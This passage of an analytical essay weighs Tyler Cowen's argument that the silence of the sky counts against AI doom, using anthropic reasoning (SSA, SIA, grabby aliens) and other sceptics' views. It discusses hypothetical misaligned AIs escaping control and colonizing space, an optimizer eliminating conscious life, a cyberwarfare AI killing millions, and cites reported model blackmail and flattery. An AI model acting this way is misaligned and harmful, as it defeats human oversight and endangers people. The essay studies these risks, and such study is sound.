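Under SSA, with civilizations at our stage and date as the reference class, the update depends on the proportion that see nothing. This is 100% in the quiet world and 58% in the crowded one, so the probability of the crowded world falls from 50% to 37%. If the AIs spread at 0.99*c*, it falls only to 49%. Under SIA, the update depends instead on the number that see nothing. This is 1,000 in the quiet world and 135 in the crowded one, so the probability of the crowded world falls to 12%, whatever the speed. Ignoring the selection effect gives the same answer. Under SIA, the places that an AI reached first count as places where we might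 have been, so our being here is evidence against the crowded world.

A discussion under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") raised the same issue. One commenter argued that an AI moving at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about a century behind its own light, so an empty sky was not surprising. Another replied that if such AIs existed, very few civilizations would still see an empty sky this late in the universe's history. That reply works under SIA. It also works under SSA if the reference class includes young civilizations from every period, because most of those with empty skies would have appeared much earlier than ours. But the reply assumes that we are late, whereas Hanson and colleagues set the rate at which civilizations appear so that our date is typical.

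With the narrow reference class, a modest assumption about speed can reverse Cowen's conclusion. In the earlier example, misaligned AIs expand visibly 90% of the time and civilizations in control 30% of the time. If the AIs spread at 0.99*c* and the civilizations in control at 0.5*c*, most of the expansions we could see coming would belong to civilizations that kept control. With the same three expected civilizations, the silence then raises the probability of high doom from 50% to 64%. We have no particular reason to expect this difference in speed, since a civilization in control could also send fast probes.

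### Grace's case that SIA makes AI a smaller threat

Years before Cowen, Katja Grace used SIA to argue for a conclusion close to his. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, she considers an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe. If we are about to create one, the entire Great Filter lies behind us. Nobody else near enough to matter can have passed it, or our surroundings would already look different, so civilizations at our stage must be extremely rare. If we are not about to create one, some of the filter may lie ahead, and civilizations at our stage can be much more common. SIA favors worlds with more of these civilizations, so it disfavors the worlds in which we are about to create such an AI.

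A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let *g* be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand visibly, and suppose we don't know, even to within many orders of magnitude, how common civilizations at our stage are. If we apply SIA and take the silence into account, each value of *g* gets a weight proportional to 1/*g*. A world where one civilization in a thousand expands gets a thousand times the weight of a world where all of them do. Hanson and colleagues note the same proportionality for their ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones.

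This restores much of the force that Cowen's argument lost to our uncertainty about the number of civilizations. With the same 90% and 30% chances of expansion as before, *g* is 0.84 under high doom and 0.36 under low doom. The probability of high doom falls from 50% to 30%, whereas without SIA the same uncertainty left it at 49%.

But *g* includes every kind of visible expansion. Grace acknowledges that the argument also makes it less likely that we will colonize space peacefully. If the 90% and 30% are swapped, so that civilizations in control expand more often than misaligned AIs do, SIA raises the probability of high doom to 70%, so the symmetry objection still holds.

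Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applies SIA to the Great Filter in general and concludes that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us. Like Cowen's arguments of 2022 and 2023, her two arguments together give us reason to worry less about expanding AI and more about survival in general. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, describes a similar trade-off without using SIA: the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less of it we can attribute to expanding AI. He also allows that life may be extremely rare while any civilization that does arise still has a real chance of losing control.

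*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the Great Filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. In a young enough universe, we would see no expanding civilizations even if every civilization were going to expand, because none would have had time. How much this objection weakens Grace's argument depends on how many civilizations could have reached us by now. A more general complaint is that SIA favors crowded universes too strongly. It favors a theory with a trillion times as many observers by a factor of a trillion, before we consider any astronomical evidence.

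### What SIA implies about our neighbors

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) uses SIA to estimate how common spacefaring civilizations are. It starts from the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe. If one civilization appeared for every 10¹⁰ stars, there would be a trillion of them, and one would almost certainly have reached us. If one appeared for every 10²⁰ stars, there would be about a hundred, and an empty sky would not be very surprising. If one appeared for every 10³⁰, we would almost certainly be alone. SIA weights the middle case 10¹⁰ times more heavily than the last, because it contains that many more civilizations like ours.

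The full calculation assumes that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. About 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced a civilization early enough and near enough to have reached us. After applying SIA and accounting for the absence of visible aliens, the median chance that a planet produces an intergalactic civilization is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 civilizations that should have arrived by now, so SIA raises that chance to roughly the highest value consistent with our seeing none.

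Finnveden estimates that, on average, other civilizations will already have colonized 95% of the reachable universe by the time ours gets there. They would eventually have taken about two thirds of the remaining 5% if we had stayed home. His prior makes life far rarer than *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* assumed, so the high estimate comes from SIA rather than from an assumption that life is common.

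These numbers support Cowen's assumption that there are many civilizations, but not the inference he draws from it. In this calculation, the universe is full of expanders but our sky is still empty, and the result is the same whether the expanders are misaligned AIs or their makers' descendants. Finnveden expects unaligned AI to colonize space too. He also sets aside Grace's question by assuming that at least one civilization in 10,000 eventually sends probes to other galaxies. Without that assumption, SIA would give a lot of weight to the possibility that hardly any civilizations ever leave home.

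### Why are we not grabby ourselves?

The grabby aliens model also relies on an anthropic step, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* identifies as an implicit use of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Hanson and his co-authors reason that if observers could keep arising around long-lived red dwarf stars, most observers would live there, and our living near a yellow star would be surprising. Grabby aliens remove the surprise by preventing those later observers from arising. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that grabby aliens would presumably fill the universe with observers of their own, so by the same reasoning we should expect to be among them, and we are not.

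One response is to restrict the reference class to civilizations that arose independently on their own planets. Barta replies that we could just as easily exclude observers near red dwarfs, and then there would be nothing for grabby aliens to explain. Aaronson reports that Hanson takes it as a brute fact that we have a human-like experience from before the expansion, and explains the other observations from there. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why we have such an experience, which is what most needs explaining if the future will be so crowded.

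Another way out is that the expanding AIs are not observers. Barta mentions unconscious AI as one possibility, though he finds none of the ways out very appealing. Lorec prefers this one in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*. On Lorec's view, most civilizations accidentally create an optimizer early in their history, and it eliminates conscious life and hoards the available energy for the rest of time. Most conscious beings who live in a civilization would then live in a young one, so our early position would be unsurprising. This would reverse Cowen's argument, because if AI doom is the usual outcome, we should expect to find ourselves here, seeing no sign of aliens.

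Grace had already noticed that SSA can support either conclusion, depending on whether AIs belong to our reference class. If they do, an AI explosion would create so many of them that we would almost certainly have been one, so we should strongly expect no explosion. If they do not, the doomsday argument implies that we should strongly expect one. That argument treats our place in the order of births as a random draw. If 200 billion humans will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two, but if 200 trillion will, it is one in 2,000. Being born this early is therefore evidence that humanity has a short future.

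So under SSA, the evidence about AI doom depends heavily on whether the machines would count as observers, which astronomical observations can't settle. Even if they would not count, Lorec's explanation is not the only one. Any future with few observers would explain our early position equally well, including one in which a war ends civilization before anyone builds the AI.

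## How does it compare with other sceptical arguments about AI doom?

Most of Cowen's case against AI doom does not depend on the Fermi paradox. He has also argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, that the pessimists have not made their case, and that few people invest as if they believed in AI doom. Other sceptics dispute particular steps in the pessimists' account of what will happen on Earth. Some of these arguments are hard to combine with the Fermi-paradox argument.

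### Radical uncertainty

In his March 2023 Marginal Revolution post "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", Cowen argued that when printing or the use of fossil fuels began, nobody had any real idea what would follow, and that AI is a change of the same kind. He concluded that any specific long-run outcome, including extinction, is improbable. He also argued that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might adapt, so people who argue about the far future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism.

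Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be long dead, but listing a hundred possibilities would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because there is no reason to think they are equally likely. History doesn't give a clear base rate either. No major invention has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%, but according to Alexander, each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a rate near 100%.

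Alexander goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. "AI kills everyone", "AI rules us" and "AI serves us" cannot all have a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify his number or Cowen's.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, rejected the idea that doom is a specific outcome. In his view, something smarter and faster than people, and able to copy itself, would take control in pursuit of almost any goal, and few goals would leave room for us. Survival is then the outcome that needs particular things to go right, and uncertainty makes the outlook worse. This reply is strong if an advanced AI's goals are close to a random draw, but much weaker if training reliably produces roughly the goals that developers want. Whether training does so is a question about machine learning, and comparisons with printing or fire can't settle it.

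Cowen's claim about bias holds up better against these replies than his claim about probability. It is a fair reason to discount long speculative arguments, though it does not establish how much to discount them. It also applies to his own Fermi argument, which depends on a forecast of how machines that nobody has seen would behave over millions of years. Cowen could answer that his opponents are the ones making the forecast, and that if they are sure an escaped AI would take everything it could reach, they should explain why none has reached us. That version of the argument does not work against a pessimist who makes no such forecast.

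### The demand for a better case

Cowen discussed AI on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. According to the episode description, which he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to restrict freedom and empower the state. He was harsher that November in a Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted. He wrote that the pessimists, unlike climate scientists, have no extensive body of peer-reviewed research behind them, and that in another context people might call this "pseudo-science".

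Alexander answers arguments of this type with an example from the coronavirus pandemic. Early on, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between humans, and they told people to relax because there was no evidence that it did, even though nobody had looked. Evidence is also missing for AIs more capable than any that exist, because nobody can run experiments on them yet. Cowen is right that this leaves the pessimists with less evidence than climate scientists have, but the optimists have no more than the pessimists. His worry about state power is a separate matter, because a danger can be real even when the proposed remedy is bad.

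### Portfolios and interest rates

In the same column, Cowen wrote that AI pessimists almost always tell him, when he asks, that they have not changed their investments. He thought anyone expecting the end of the world could probably profit at some point before then by betting on volatility and against the stock market, or could at least give money away while it still did some good. Yet risk premiums, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high.

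Cowen was still making this argument in 2026. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buying options that pay out if the market soars. These people expect AI to transform the economy and think it might then kill everyone, but only the transformation matters to an investor. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing that their financial advice is so hard to tell apart from the optimists'.

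Interest rates may offer a better test. In September 2026 Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, passed on a remark by Yglesias that rates would shoot up in an all-or-nothing scenario, since nobody would lend at 5% if they would either never be repaid or miss a stock boom. The effect of extinction risk alone can be roughly calculated. If savers all came to expect a 30% chance of extinction over 20 years, spread evenly, the risk would be about 1.8% a year, and they would want roughly 1.8 percentage points more interest to make up for it. A 5% chance would add only a quarter of a point, which ordinary movements in rates would hide.

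Calm markets suggest that most investors don't expect doom soon, but they are little evidence against a small or distant risk. They are also weaker evidence that the investors are right. In most markets, someone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it, but a trader who correctly foresees extinction has no use for the winnings unless prices move well before the end. Cowen's argument therefore depends on his "intermediate period", which a sudden takeover would not provide.

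### The 97% problem

In his December 2022 talk at St Andrews, which New Savanna quotes, Cowen said he was "just not that optimistic about the alignment agenda", the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Aligning 97% of systems would be a phenomenal success, he said, but if AI is powerful enough to destroy everything, the other 3% could still reproduce and take over. Many pessimists would endorse this argument. Eleven months later, in the Bloomberg column, he wrote that he was optimistic about aligning AI with human interests.

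The two statements are compatible if Cowen thinks that no AI will be powerful enough for a few failures to be fatal. But he can't assume that in the Fermi argument, which depends on AIs being able to cross interstellar space. If such AIs exist, the 97% reasoning applies to aliens as well, and nearly every civilization with many powerful systems would lose control of at least one. If those AIs then expanded, the silence would be very surprising even if there had been only a handful of such civilizations. Cowen could reconcile his views by citing the silence as his reason for giving up the 2022 reasoning, but he doesn't do so in the Bloomberg column.

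Cowen's policy advice doesn't depend on the odds of alignment. He told the St Andrews audience that he could see the case for stopping AI everywhere if someone had a magic wand. Since nobody does, he thinks the choice is whether the United States or China gets there first. Mowshowitz allowed that a race might be the lesser evil, for instance if the chance of death were 50% with America in front and 75% with China in front (numbers he did not endorse). But he insisted that this would not justify treating the 50% as if it were close to zero.

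Cowen also expects AI to lower existential risk on balance, because better science would help against asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. Protection from natural hazards would reduce that risk only slightly. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and with a 0.1% chance of extinction per century it would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, ignoring the fact that only survivors can make this calculation. Removing every natural risk would probably not offset even a 1% risk from AI this century. Cowen's case therefore has to rest on human-made dangers, and he concedes that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

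### Which premise each sceptic denies

The usual case for doom assumes that AI will become powerful quickly, that some systems will have goals nobody intended, and that people will fail to correct them in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the assumptions about speed and control in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, arguing that inventions may come quickly but organizations take decades to adapt to them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it major ones, so one that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximizer would fail long before it had any power. The best reply is that competition may lead companies and armies to give AI systems power before they have finished testing them.

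Robin Hanson is also sceptical of AI doom, though his grabby aliens model makes the absence of visible aliens less informative. In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", excerpted in Panickssery (2023), he puts the chance of a sudden takeover by one self-improving system at much less than 1%. Such a takeover would require an advance that is abrupt, improves abilities across the board, and stays exclusive to one project for a long time. Hanson considers each of these features rare and the combination rarer still. The system would then have to become an agent whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, even though they test and monitor it heavily.

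A commenter, Vasco Grilo, objected that some of these conditions are correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would probably also advance abruptly. If three conditions are independent and each has a 10% chance, all three hold one time in 1,000. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, all three hold one time in 200. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that the danger doesn't require a sudden takeover. He imagined a case that Hanson's low figure doesn't cover, in which a government in a crisis orders a cyberwarfare AI to weaken an enemy. The AI follows its instructions literally, hacks the systems that control airports, dams and power plants, and kills millions before the enemy releases its own AI.

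In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the evidence that AIs will develop unintended goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives AIs alien preferences, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. The critics answer that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through a genome that holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. Developers should therefore be able to predict an AI's preferences from what they train it to do. The critics add that the bad behavior the book cites, such as blackmail, antisemitism and flattery, is recognizably human, and that developers have made successive models more controllable by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

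Commenters on the essay replied that some dangers would not appear until systems were much more capable, so the argument for them has to be logical rather than empirical. One also pointed out that human-like motives are not very reassuring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could be a disaster. Both replies have merit, but the demand for testable predictions is still reasonable. A theory that predicts friendly behavior from both safe and dangerous systems gains no support when a system behaves well, and it cannot justify near-certainty.

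Cowen's Fermi argument is a kind of test of the pessimists' picture. If alien AIs had limitless appetites, astronomers could see the effects, but they have found none. Because the evidence comes from astronomy, the test doesn't depend on how training works or how fast companies adopt new tools. It does require Cowen to grant the pessimists that AI can become powerful enough to act without its makers, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If AI is a normal technology everywhere, alien AIs stay under control, and that explains the silence too. The silence is therefore consistent with each of the sceptics' accounts and can't be used to decide which is right.

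### Fast progress and earthbound harms

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. If the trend continued, models would go from tasks that take a working week to ones that take a working year in about 20 months.

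The pace of improvement METR has measured undermines optimism that depends on the technology improving slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that METR measures what models can do, not how quickly institutions use them. Hanson can point out that a steady exponential is the opposite of an abrupt jump. But all three, like Barnett and colleagues, count on people having time to notice and fix problems, and at this pace people have less time with each generation of models.

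The speed of AI progress hardly affects the Fermi argument, which concerns civilizations that could have built AI millions or billions of years ago. Whether we build advanced AI in 2027 or 2127 makes no difference to what we see around other stars. Rapid progress slightly strengthens the assumption that civilizations like ours go on to build advanced AI, but it isn't evidence about whether such an AI would leave its home planet.

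For the same reason, the argument doesn't cover harm that stays on Earth. A distant astronomer could find no trace of Miller's cyberwar, or of an AI that seized permanent control of one planet and stayed there. Sceptics who argue from how people build and supervise AI at least address these cases, whether or not they are right.

### Cowen's latest view

Cowen now expects AI to bring large but slow changes. In his February 2026 interview on The Long Game, he predicted that AI would make the world very different within 10 to 15 years but not within five, because government, universities and nonprofits make up almost half the American economy and are hard to change. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) relays a summary of a keynote in which he argued that human bottlenecks would limit the rise in economic growth to about half a percentage point, from a base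 of 2%. He is not sceptical about the technology itself, and wrote in a Free Press column that summer, soon after an AI-focused hedge fund had lost $35 billion in two weeks, that AI had "a clear path for further progress".

In the February interview, he gave no probability of doom but said that the theories that AI will kill us or put everyone out of work are not "close to being true". He compared employees who resign from AI companies over safety to someone quitting an electricity company in Edison's day because it had no plan to stop people from killing with electricity. He worries instead that AI will force societies to rebuild their institutions, as the United States did after its revolution, and that they may do it badly.
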